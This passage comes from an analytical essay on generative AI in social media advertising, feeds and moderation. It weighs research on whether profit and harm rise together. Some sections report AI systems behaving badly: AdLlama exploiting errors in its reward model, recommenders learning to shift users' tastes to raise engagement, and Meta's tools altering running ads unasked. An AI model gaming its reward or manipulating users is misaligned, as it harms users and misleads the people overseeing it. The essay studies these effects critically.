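Meta's aim goes well beyond text. In 2025 remarks quoted by Social Media Today, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, looked forward to a time when a business would only have to state its objective and connect a bank account. "You don't need any creative, you don't need any targeting demographic," he said. "Creative" is the industry's word for an ad's text and pictures.

Much of that had arrived by late 2026. In Meta's automated campaigns, the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and some material, and the system decides the rest, according to PPC Land. In June 2026, at the Cannes Lions advertising festival, Meta presented its tools as a single platform for making, testing and launching ads. TechRadar's *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* says the advertiser is meant to provide a product catalogue and brand material,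 and the software to build the most effective format for each viewer in real time. Meio & Mensagem's *Meta lança ferramentas e agentes de IA para anunciantes* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Meta introduced tools for creating a campaign by conversation, describing the audience in ordinary language and turning still images into video. Hutchinson's *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* (2026) notes that Meta was still testing some of that month's additions, including better conversational guidance.

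Annualized spending through the automated campaigns rose from roughly $20 billion at the end of 2024 to $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and more than $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land. The latest rate is equivalent to nearly a third of Meta's advertising revenue in that quarter. These figures include all spending through campaigns that the software runs, whoever wrote the ads, so they don't measure how much advertising is machine-written.

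Advertisers don't deliberately choose all of the automation. In January 2025, Meta removed an option to exclude people with particular interests or traits from an ad's audience, saying that ads performed 22% better without it. That October, it began allowing up to 5% of a budget to go by default to each placement the advertiser has excluded, such as a particular part of Instagram.

Meta says that advertisers now earn $4.13 in revenue for every dollar they spend on its ads, 25% more than in 2022, which implies about $3.30 then, before any of these generative tools existed. The increase also includes the effect of other changes since 2022, such as better prediction by models like GEM. Revenue is also not profit. A shop that pays $3 for the goods it sells for $4.13 would make 13 cents after paying $1 for the ad. The benefit could still be considerable for small businesses, which can now run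 a campaign without a copywriter or an agency. Jiang and colleagues list this among the main attractions of their method.

Automation has also weakened the most important check in the AdLlama study. In 2024, generated text could run only after the advertiser had picked it. *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026) describes complaints from agencies that Meta's tools had added links, translated copy and generated images in running campaigns without being asked. One agency, Exverus, pulled live ads to remove the changes. Businesses can turn the features off, but they may have to do so campaign by campaign.

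Under Meta's new commercial terms, in force since 30 October 2026, advertisers are "solely responsible" for whatever its AI features create or change, Rijo reports, citing Adweek's reading of the text. Previously, advertisers took responsibility for AI output when they chose to use the tools. The new terms also cover features that Meta switches on itself, and they include a warning that the output may be inaccurate. Businesses accept the terms by continuing to advertise. If a generated image misrepresents a product, the contract puts the risk on a company that may never have seen the image. Meta, which designed the tool, would lose little from the mistake unless advertisers left or someone outside the contract held it to account.

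### Chatbot conversations as a source of data

Generative models also supply the advertising system with information about users. More than a billion people use Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, each month. Meta (2025) announced in October that from 16 December it would use people's spoken and typed conversations with its AI features to personalise the ads and posts they see. In Meta's example, a person who chats about hiking then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots.

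Meta presents this as one more signal alongside likes and follows. That describes the mechanism accurately, but conversations contain different information. A like is a reaction to something the feed has already shown, while people in a conversation raise their own subjects and often explain what they want and why. For example, a question about which boots suit a beginner with wide feet might tell an advertiser more than a year of likes.

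Meta says it does not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people ads. It makes this promise only about ads, although the announcement also covers posts. Chats on WhatsApp do not affect a person's other accounts unless the person has linked the accounts in Meta's Accounts Center. The Keyword and ClickZ Meta Insider, a trade newsletter, both report that people can opt out only by not using the chatbot. The newsletter adds that the rollout at first left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

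Roytburg (2025), reporting on the announcement for Fortune, relayed an expert's prediction that the next step would be bots designed to keep people talking. Once conversations improve ad targeting, longer ones are worth more to the company, which gives it a reason to prolong them that it would not have if it only charged a subscription. The change in data policy does not by itself show that Meta has acted on this incentive.

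### Feeds made entirely by AI

In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes, a feed inside the Meta AI app in which every video is AI-generated. Users can make clips by typing a prompt, and can browse, alter and share other people's clips. A month later, Meta (2025) told investors that "retention is looking good so far", meaning that people were coming back. According to PPC Land, the company also said that image and video creation in the app had risen more than tenfold since the launch.

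By February 2026 Meta was testing Vibes as a standalone app, citing strong early use. eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026) describes the test as a challenge to OpenAI's AI-video product. The first version was available in Brazil and Mexico, and Social Media Today called it an endless feed of "soulless" video.

These figures are weak evidence that people want such feeds. The tenfold rise could represent many clips or few, because the starting point is undisclosed. It also measures clips made, which may far outnumber the clips anyone wanted to watch. Meta did not say how long people watched or whether the feed earned any money.

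A generated feed matters to the argument about profit and harm mainly because a platform could train the video generator on viewing time. Jiang and colleagues point out that their method works wherever there is a measurable outcome, and viewing time is an obvious one for a video feed. Kuaishou's recommender already trains on playing time, but it can only choose among existing videos. If a company trained a video generator on the same reward, the clips would shift towards whatever kept people watching. Meta gave investors figures on how much people used Vibes, but these don't show whether it trains its video models this way.

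### Writing aids in online discussion

Most generated text on social media probably appears under the name of a person who used an AI tool to write a post or reply. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) tested how such tools affect conversation. They recruited a representative sample of 680 people in the United States and put them in groups of five on a discussion site built for the study. Each group discussed three topics in random order, for ten minutes each: cats versus dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income.

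Some groups had no AI. The others had one of four tools. Comments were longer on average with every tool, and every tool also brought more dislikes. The other results varied:

| Tool | Effects on taking part | Effects on readers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with an AI assistant | More willing to join online discussions | Comments seen as less informative and lower in quality; replies rated lower |
| Suggested replies that agree, disagree or stay neutral | More willing to join online discussions | More "love" reactions; replies rated slightly higher, on weak evidence |
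| Feedback on a draft | Longer comments only | Replies rated lower |
| Conversation starters | More equal participation; comments more likely to get a reply | Comments seen as less informative and lower in quality; replies rated lower |

The conversation starters are the most relevant case for a platform that ranks by engagement. They drew more replies and spread participation more evenly, but readers thought less of what they read. This tool would count as a success under a value model that gives a large weight to replies, as Twitter's did in 2023. Higher engagement does not always come with lower quality, since suggested replies made people more eager to take part without a clear loss of quality.

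The loss of quality has several possible causes. With the chat assistant, the average comment grew from about 19 words to 29, and the padding may have annoyed people. Participants also called the AI's writing generic, impersonal or robotic. Suspicion of AI use may have contributed too. Participants without AI tools believed that about 14% of the others were using them, and this rose to between 38% and 44% when the tools were available. The experiment can't fully separate dislike of the text from dislike of AI help in writing it. Møller and colleagues also report that conversation got worse after an AI-assisted comment, even among people who weren't using AI.

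Few people in the chat groups simply pasted in what the AI wrote, as only 13% to 16% of comments shared wording with the assistant's output. About a quarter of the prompts in these groups were attempts to check facts, rising to 40% when the subject was oats. People who used suggested replies chose to agree with the previous speaker 49% of the time and to disagree 21% of the time, and they favored agreement more strongly on oats and politics than on cats. This suggests that AI replies need not make arguments angrier, at least when users can choose the stance and nobody has trained the tool to provoke a response.

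Participants generally liked the tools and said they would probably use them on a real platform, with average answers between 3.5 and 4.0 on a five-point scale. But the trial lasted only half an hour and took place among strangers. People who expect to meet the same readers again may take more care over what they post, or tire sooner of reading what others wrote with an assistant's help.

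## The argument that profit and harm grow together

Critics made their case against these systems before most of them existed. In May 2023, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt argued in *AI Is About to Make Social Media (Much) More Toxic* that generative AI would probably worsen the existing ills of social media (Haidt and Schmidt, 2023). Meta began offering advertisers text written by an LLM six months later. Haidt summarises the essay as four threats in *AI Will Soon Make Social Media Much More Harmful to Liberal Democracy*. AI would fill public conversation with garbage, and it would give companies, criminals and foreign agents personalised "super-influencers" to work through. It would also make social media more addictive for children, and it would strengthen authoritarian governments while weakening democracies, especially polarised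 ones such as the United States.

In a passage that he and Haidt cut from their first draft, Schmidt admitted that every platform wanted more engagement and that people in the industry thought this was healthy. They then discovered that partisanship and "us-versus-them" were among the strongest drivers of engagement. In *Why Haidt and Schmidt’s Proposed Social Media Reforms Are Insufficient*, Ravi Iyer, who once worked on Facebook's civic integrity team, agreed with this diagnosis and objected only to the remedies, which included verifying users and raising the minimum age to 16.

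The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit co-founded by Tristan Harris, makes a similar argument about chatbots. It has described the competition for attention on social media as a "race to the bottom of the brain stem". In a conversation published by the center, the host says the incentive to engage people remains, but companies now compete for "our affection and even our intimacy". The center's *The Issues* describes chatbots that flatter people to keep them talking, and its *What's at Stake* accuses leading AI companies of putting engagement and market dominance above users' wellbeing, as social media companies did.

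Haidt told USA Today in 2025 that AI would take social media's "pathways of harm" and "multiply them" (Mattingly, *Expert Warns of Next Online Danger Coming for Kids*). In an April 2026 interview, Harris described the whole AI industry as a "race to the bottom" and said it is building technology faster than people can learn to govern it (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026).

### Four premises

These writers do not set out their case as a formal argument, but it seems to need four premises:

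1. Platforms optimise engagement, which is a proxy for what they and their users really want.
2. Some harmful content scores well on engagement.
3. Generative models remove the limit set by what people happen to post, so platforms and advertisers can produce as much high-scoring content as they like.
4. Other people bear most of the cost of the harm, so the platform has little reason to prevent it.

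If all four are true, better generative models should raise profit and harm together. The argument also depends on the assumption that engagement brings in money.

Few people dispute that platforms optimise a proxy, but it is less obvious why this should do harm rather than just less good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) offer a proof in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* and illustrate it with a social media feed. The feed's designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety of posts and community wellbeing, and total value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can sum to at most 100. The best possible result is 5 of each, for a total of 20.

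Suppose the feed starts with revenue and engagement quality at 3 each and variety and wellbeing at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8 (the starting figures are invented). The designer tells the software to increase only revenue and engagement quality, because wellbeing in particular is very hard to measure. The total first rises to 20, then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement quality at about 7.07 each and variety and wellbeing at zero.

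Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed goal that omits some of what people care about will eventually make them worse off, with no limit on how much worse. The conditions are that the things people care about compete for a limited resource, that the omitted ones can decline far enough, and that no amount of the others can make up for their loss. Feeds fit the first condition well, since a minute spent on one post can't be spent on another. Whether they meet the other two is debatable. Companies also revise their goals, as YouTube did when it stopped ranking by clicks, and in the same framework regular revisions can make optimisation beneficial again.

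Schmidt's recollection supports the modest claim that some harmful content is engaging. But profit and harm can grow together even when the content is harmless. *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (2026) models a platform that gains from every post it shows, while each additional post uses up some of the user's attention. Such a platform gains by keeping people scrolling after the next post is no longer worth the effort.

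Only the claim about supply depends on generative AI. Digiday's *The synthetic scroll has arrived with Meta’s Vibes and OpenAI’s Sora* quotes Craig Elimeliah, a marketing executive, whose biggest fear is what happens "when production costs collapse and content floods the market". The political scientist Jose Marichal suggests in Fortune (2025) that generated videos are compelling because they look realistic but show implausible things. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people think about AI slop, compares slop to fast food and argues that the way platforms pay creators forces them to mass-produce it.

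*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) offers some theoretical support for the expected flood of generated content. In its simulation, creators switched entirely to AI generation unless the platform compensated manual work. But the generative model's output also narrowed over time and had collapsed around a single point by the tenth round, so an audience might well find the larger supply dull.

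Haidt writes that social media and AI create market failures that governments have to address. The Knight First Amendment Institute group that described feeds as built primarily for advertisers gives one reason by comparing feeds with cars. Tempered glass, which breaks into relatively safe pieces, did not become mandatory until nearly 30 years after the first Model T. Today independent agencies crash-test cars, and buyers can compare the results. Nobody outside the companies can collect similar data on feeds, so users can't compare them to choose a safer one.

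Users can still leave, and *Bonsai* (2025) cites an argument by Kleinberg and colleagues that a platform which pushes engagement too far will drive them away and lose their future value. According to *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a platform would want what is best for its viewers if it could turn all of their benefit into advertising revenue. It cannot, because viewers know things about their own tastes that the platform does not, so its interests differ from theirs. Both arguments concern people who use the platform. Someone hurt by a false rumour may not have an account, and so cannot put pressure on the platform by leaving.

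### A toy model

A toy model shows how even a weak link between engagement and harm could matter a lot. Suppose a platform has several variants of a post, each with an engagement score and a harm score. Both scores follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them is 0.2, so engagement accounts for only 4% of the variation in harm. The platform shows the most engaging variant and ignores harm.

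The highest of several random draws tends to be higher when there are more draws. For 5 variants its expected value is 1.16, and for 500 it is 3.04. With these distributions, the expected harm of the winning variant is simply the correlation multiplied by its expected engagement:

expected harm = 0.2 × expected engagement

| Variants | Expected engagement | Expected harm | Chance that harm is above 2 |
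|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.23 | 4% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.45 | 6% |
| 500 | 3.04 | 0.61 | 8% |

Meta's Text Generation lets an advertiser run five versions of an ad. In the model, going from 5 to 500 versions raises both engagement and harm about 2.6 times and roughly doubles the chance of showing something very harmful, even though nobody intends any harm.

There is a simple reply. The platform can rank on a different score:

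score = engagement − 0.2 × harm

If the platform subtracts harm from engagement, weighted by their correlation of 0.2, the new score is uncorrelated with harm. Choosing the highest score then brings expected harm back to 0, the average. Expected engagement falls only from 3.04 to 2.98, because the platform keeps √(1 − 0.2²), or 98%, of the gain from selection. In this model, profit and harm therefore rise together only if the company refuses to give up 2% of that gain.

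The platform must give up more engagement to return harm to average if the two are more closely linked. It loses 13% of the engagement gain at a correlation of 0.5, and 40% at 0.8. The loss also grows if the platform measures harm badly. Suppose the correlation is still the original 0.2, but the platform has only a rough harm score, which has a correlation of 0.5 with real harm and errors unrelated to engagement. The platform must then double the weight on this score, and the loss rises from 2% to about 8%. If the rough score has a correlation of only 0.2 with real harm, the loss is 31%. The problem could be worse with a generative model that learns from the combined score, since training could find variants whose harm the platform fails to detect. Something similar happened when too much training led AdLlama to exploit the errors in its reward model.

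The result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the correlation is positive. If it were −0.2, the same search through 500 variants would reduce expected harm by 0.61 standard deviations. The mathematics doesn't determine the sign, which may well differ between political news and shoe advertisements. The scores are also relative, so a standard deviation of harm among 500 honest ads for a bookshop might be too small to matter.

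The model also treats the variants as independent, although 500 versions of an ad from one LLM are likely to resemble each other. And five is a low starting point for a feed, since Twitter's software already chose from about 1,500 candidates per request in 2023. Multiplying that number by a hundred would add about 1.1 standard deviations to engagement and 0.22 to harm, compared with 1.9 and 0.37 for the increase from 5 to 500.

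The bell curve matters too, because it makes extreme scores very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies proxies whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are more common than in a bell curve. The option with the highest score then tends to have an enormous error, and in many such cases further optimisation eventually produces no real benefit. With milder errors, optimising an imperfect proxy can keep raising the true value.

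Finally, the platform in the toy model makes only one choice, whereas a real feed makes a long series of them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that very small errors in the proxy can then be enough to make a system miss its real goal. In its main example, a system can move on to its real goal or stay in a state that is useful only as a step towards it. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the intermediate state, the system gets the highest average score by staying there forever. By the same logic, a feed that gets credit for each minute someone spends looking for a recipe might score highest if the person never finds one.

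### Changing users instead of serving them

A feed can also change what people like, which gives a recommender another way to raise its score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a system that engineers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The accuracy figure can't show whether the system improved by making better predictions or by changing its users, or driving some of them away, so that those who remain are easier to predict.

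A system with such an incentive may not learn to act on it. In one test, a program had to guess two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for both was zero. The researchers added a loophole in which guessing above 0.5 for one number made the other less variable, and so easier to guess, in the next round. An ordinary learning program did not use the loophole, because doing so made its current guess worse.

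The outcome changed when the researchers kept the same stated goal but added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Copies that happened to use the loophole did better in later rounds and multiplied.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. Seeing an article on a topic increased a reader's interest in it, and readers who disliked the top article came back less often. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but readers' interests also changed more, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type of reader was left. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, perhaps because weaker ones could not learn to benefit from changing their audience. They also tried moving programs between separate audiences so that none would benefit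 from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

The researchers built the changes in readers into their simulation, so their results cannot show that real feeds work this way. But they show that the choice of training method can strengthen the effect without anyone intending it. Companies often select recommenders in a broadly similar way, by trying out versions on live users and keeping the best.

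Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured what users might lose. They also used simulated people, whose tastes drifted towards whatever the feed made it convenient to like. Users with certain tastes made more predictable choices, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people towards those tastes. The researchers compared a recommender that considered only the next reaction with others that used reinforcement learning to look further ahead. They scored each one by users' tastes at the time, by the tastes users began with, and by the tastes they would have developed if the feed had been random:

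| Recommender | Engagement, by current tastes | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next reaction only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Looking ahead raised engagement by 31%, while the value of what people consumed, judged by their original tastes, fell to about zero. A survey at the end would probably have missed this drop, because the content suited users' new tastes. The comparison is with a random feed because tastes also change for harmless reasons, and a system that froze them would not be ideal either.

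Carroll and colleagues describe the engagement lost to the penalty as slight. The loss is about 8% compared with the short-sighted recommender, but nearly 30% for a company that already optimises long-term engagement, far more than the 2% in the toy model. They chose a setting in which manipulation would increase engagement, and they note that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice. A generative model could strengthen the incentive to manipulate, since it could write a post that shifts someone's tastes rather than having to find one.

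Users may be able to protect themselves. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, show mathematically that people who are aware of a feed's influence can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions by consuming less, while still getting some benefit from the platform. But they have to notice the influence first, which is difficult when the feed has changed what they want.

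### How creators respond

Rankings change what people make as well as what they like. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete to be recommended. They can raise engagement by improving quality, which users like, or by adding tricks such as clickbait, which take less effort but which users dislike. Users skip content when they would be better off doing something else, so a creator can add tricks only to content that is good enough to make up for them. At equilibrium, when no creator can gain by changing strategy alone, content with more tricks also tends to have higher quality. The researchers found the same pattern in Twitter data.

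In the model, making tricks more expensive can lower the average quality of what people consume, because creators then use fewer tricks and need less quality to make up for them. Applied to the amplification argument, the same reasoning suggests that AI that makes tricks cheaper could raise average quality, although the extra tricks might cancel out the benefit to users.

Immorlica and colleagues also find that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than picking at random from the posts they would accept, which supports the critics. However, once creators have adapted, ranking by engagement can also produce less engagement than ranking by quality would. In that case the platform loses along with its users, so profit and harm do not rise together, and the company has a strong incentive to fix the problem. It may not be able to, because quality is often impossible to observe directly.

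### A test with live rankings

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues tested a feedback loop of this general kind on people in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026). In May and June 2025, they showed 432 US residents ranked lists of ten news articles on gender policies, vaccination, immigration or climate change. The articles in each list covered the same event, with two from each of five political positions ranging from extreme left to extreme right. Participants picked one article to read and then said whether they would like or share it on social media.

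An article was about 9% more likely to be clicked than the one directly below it, so the top article was roughly twice as likely to be clicked as the bottom one. People also preferred articles that matched their own views. Those with extreme views chose such articles about 1.5 times as often as chance would predict, and they would have liked or shared about half of what they read, compared with 30% to 40% for everyone else. If likes and shares move articles up the list, people with extreme views will have more influence over the order, and others will then click on the articles they have promoted.

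The researchers built this into two rankings and tested them with 1,534 participants. In the neutral ranking, each click gave an article one point, likes and shares added none, and everyone saw the same order. In the other, a like or share added 100 points, and participants on the left, centre and right each had a ranking based only on their own group's behaviour. Each list had about 250 visitors and changed as they used it.

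Centrist articles did best in the neutral ranking, with an average position of 2.4. In the personalised ranking, they fell to 3.9 for left-leaning participants and 5.5 for right-leaning ones. Extreme-right articles rose from 7.7 to 3.2 for right-leaning participants, and extreme-left articles rose from 6.0 to 4.1 for left-leaning ones. Both groups clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often in relative terms. Clicks on centrist news fell by 15% to 20%, while participants in the centre behaved much as before.

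Clicks became more extreme on all four topics, though the increase was not statistically significant for climate change. The gap between what the left and the right read widened on every topic except gender. The main statistical tests treated each click as independent, although earlier clicks affected the lists that later participants saw. Grouping the clicks into blocks of 10 to 50 gave the same pattern of significant results. Each combination of topic and ranking had only three lists, too few for a test that compared whole lists.

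This is good evidence that such a ranking can shift what people read, at least over a few hundred visits. It is weaker evidence that rewarding engagement caused the shift, because D'Ignazi and colleagues switched on personalisation and the reward for likes at the same time. In their simulations, which varied the two separately, personalisation had the stronger effect on the gap between left and right. The reward was also extreme, since a click with a like counted 101 times as much as a click alone. In Twitter's 2023 weights, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. But real platforms also collect comments and other reactions, which the researchers think could make the effect stronger. They did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed, and every article came from an existing news outlet, so they did not test the effect of adding AI-generated articles.

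## The arguments that the benefits are larger or the danger overstated

Two groups reject the amplification argument. The platforms say that better prediction helps users and advertisers, and that AI also removes harmful content more accurately than older methods did. Some sceptical researchers argue, without endorsing those claims, that generative AI changes little about misinformation because misinformation was never limited by a shortage of falsehoods. A reader can accept either argument and reject the other.

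### The platforms' case

On one view, a platform's profit is a sign of benefit, because the platform earns more only when it matches people with things they want. For example, a small firm that makes left-handed scissors cannot afford to advertise to everyone. If a model can find the few thousand people who want such scissors, the firm makes sales it would otherwise have missed, the buyers learn of something useful, and everyone else sees one fewer irrelevant ad. The platform's ad revenue also keeps the service free, which matters most to people who could not afford a subscription.

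Meta's newest figures fit this account. Meta says improvements in ad ranking brought 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions (such as purchases) on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results*). Conversions grew faster than clicks, so the extra clicks probably did not come only from people who were just curious. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that faster revenue growth shows the spending on AI is paying off, though Adams (2026), in *Meta touts industry-leading ad revenue growth, but AI unease rises*, notes that not everyone is convinced.

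Better prediction does not necessarily make advertising cheaper. In the auction described earlier, an ad worth $0.12 per showing beat one worth $0.10. Suppose the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up, a common auction rule. A thousand showings then cost $100 and bring 15 purchases, at $6.67 each. If better prediction raises both advertisers' response rates by 15.7%, the runner-up's offer rises too, and the winner pays $115.70 for about 17.4 purchases. The winner sells more and Meta earns more, but each sale still costs $6.67. The recent rise in Meta's average price per ad is consistent with this, although it has other possible causes.

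Small firms gain more clearly from the falling cost of making an ad. An agency fee of $2,000 adds $20 to the cost of each sale for a shop that makes 100 sales, but 20 cents for a company that makes 10,000, so software that removes the fee helps the shop far more.

Independent evidence on the returns to advertising is older and less favourable. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a sceptical paper by Simon and Altay (2025), cites a meta-analysis of 751 estimates of the short-term effect of brand advertising between 1940 and 2004. Spending 1% more on ads raised sales by about 0.12% on average, with a median of 0.05%. For a shop with $1 million in sales and a $50,000 advertising budget, another $5,000 of ads would add $12,000 in sales at the average rate and $5,000 at the median, before subtracting the cost of the goods. Those data predate social media, and targeted ads may well do better.

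A sale is also weak evidence that the buyer benefited. Platforms count a purchase as a conversion even if the buyer regrets it the next morning, and a click on an alarming headline as engagement even if the reader wishes they hadn't clicked. They do have some better evidence, such as the slight rise in satisfaction that YouTube measured when it tested PLUM. But in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, engagement rose even as people got less of what they had originally wanted, and a platform could not distinguish these two outcomes from clicks alone.

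The argument from free services defends advertising in general, since Facebook was free before generative models existed, whereas the amplification argument concerns what those models add. Many people would probably pay more to keep using Meta's apps than the 19 cents a day Meta earns from showing each of them ads. Economists measure this kind of benefit as consumer surplus, the gap between what something is worth to a person and what the person pays for it. That measure leaves out any harm to people who do not use the service.

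### What AI moderation catches and misses

The platforms have a stronger case when they say that large language models (LLMs) can find content that older filters missed. An LLM can often tell a threat from a quotation of one, which a filter that looks for banned words cannot do. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta's latest moderation tools are built on LLMs. In one case, Meta's AI detected a fake sporting goods site from its combination of a real logo, suspiciously low prices and an odd web address.

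Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, one AI system caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system in the tests stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their log-in details, none of which any review team had caught. The new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, while the older ones covered about 80 languages.

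The average improvement is smaller. Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that, in November 2026, Meta said its AI made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. If human reviewers caught 600 of 1,000 violating posts and wrongly removed 200 harmless ones (invented figures), AI with those improvements would catch 660 and wrongly remove 174. That is worth having, although 340 violating posts would stay up.

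Meta employees gave the Guardian a much worse account. They said the AI misses nuance, particularly outside English, and takes down posts it shouldn't, and that some of the remaining teams have half their former staff. Both accounts could be accurate, because an average can hide poor results in particular languages and employees hear mainly about the failures.

The conflict is sharpest over appeals. In March, Meta wrote that people would make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that wrongly banned users could often appeal only to more AI. By then AI was doing half of Meta's content review, and the company planned to replace 90% of its review staff, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*.

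Independent tests are less favourable than Meta's, though none examined Meta's systems. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared human reviewers with several models on content that advertisers would not want beside their ads. The humans had higher F1 scores in every category. The F1 score combines the share of flagged items that break the rules with the share of rule-breaking items that get flagged. The models included GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed, so the ranking may have changed.

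*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes a failure that may be harder to fix by making models more capable. Even models that were reasonably good at recognising reclaimed slurs, insults that members of a group use among themselves without hostility, still tended to treat them as hateful or toxic. These models recognised the use but applied the wrong rule, and a more capable model could make the same mistake.

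Moderation by people and AI together still makes some mistakes. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two researchers labelled posts from Bluesky, a smaller network that uses both people and AI. They judged that about 16% of the posts Bluesky had moderated were safe, and that 2.7% of a random sample of posts were unsafe.

Meta's best-known accuracy figure is hard to interpret. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted in a quarter. If people posted 200 billion items, Meta could have wrongly removed up to 200 million. The percentage would look small even if a large share of removals were wrong, because it is calculated from everything posted, nearly all of which no moderator would consider removing. Meta also took down 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them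 before anyone reported them, but these figures don't show how many scam ads it missed.

Prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, is a better measure because it includes content that moderators missed. It stayed roughly flat in most categories at the end of 2025, before most of the new systems were in use. Future reports may not settle the matter either, because Meta is starting to use AI to measure prevalence as well. If the measurement system misses the same violations as the moderation system, the statistics will no longer include them.

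Accuracy also depends on the rules it is measured against. If Meta permits a comment that it used to forbid, it doesn't count leaving the comment up as a mistake, however good the detector is. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025.

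### Falsehood was already cheap

Sceptics note that a false story does nothing until someone sees it, and that generative AI does not give people more time to read. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that a larger supply would increase consumption only if falsehoods were scarce or people wanted more of them than they could find. They see no evidence for either. False stories are already free and abundant, and most go unnoticed. The few people who consume a lot of them tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and they seek these stories out.

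They respond to the worry about quality by pointing out that most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets, and that generative AI can improve reliable journalism as well as fakes. They estimate that the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable news before it gained more reading than reliable news did. If 10 of every 1,000 stories a person reads are false, and reliable stories become 1% more appealing, the person reads about 10 more reliable stories. Reading of false stories would have to double to match that increase. If 50 of every 1,000 were false, it would have to rise by 19%. The calculation is sound as an average, but misinformation consumption is concentrated in a small group, so a change within that group could matter a great deal while barely moving the average.

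Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar conclusion in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that getting a falsehood into people's feeds is much harder than creating it, and that generative AI doesn't make it any easier. Their example is a crude AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon. The image briefly moved the stock market, but an old photograph of a bombing could have done the same. It spread because the account that posted it had a blue check mark, which made it look like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers retweeted it.

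*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute after the 2024 elections, examines 78 cases of AI use that the magazine WIRED had collected from around the world. According to the summary quoted in Schneier's *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, half of the uses were not deceptive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. This is useful evidence against that year's predictions about election deepfakes, though the collection leaves out any fake that nobody recognised.

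Some people who work on propaganda agree that deceptive deepfakes were rarer than feared but dispute the explanation. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious to limit legal and reputational risks. If fear of being caught is what prevents deception, it will not deter an anonymous operator abroad.

The sceptics also see the alarm as part of a historical pattern. Simon and Altay borrow the phrase "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics" to describe how institutions overreact to each new medium. They add that people regularly think others are more gullible than themselves. These are good reasons to discount confident predictions, but they are weak evidence about any particular technology. Simon, Altay and Mercier themselves credit the rarity of misinformation in rich democracies to the work of journalists, fact-checkers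 and other professionals, and some of that work was a response to earlier alarms.

### How the sceptics' position has changed

In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote that it was unproven whether generative AI could write more persuasive personalised messages. Two years later, Simon and Altay wrote that LLMs are clearly persuasive, though not necessarily more so than the best existing messages, and that reaching people with LLMs still costs more than ordinary campaigning. They also treat honest and dishonest users less alike than before. They now assume that cheap, high-quality content helps producers of misinformation more than it helps newsrooms, because those producers have little reputation to lose.

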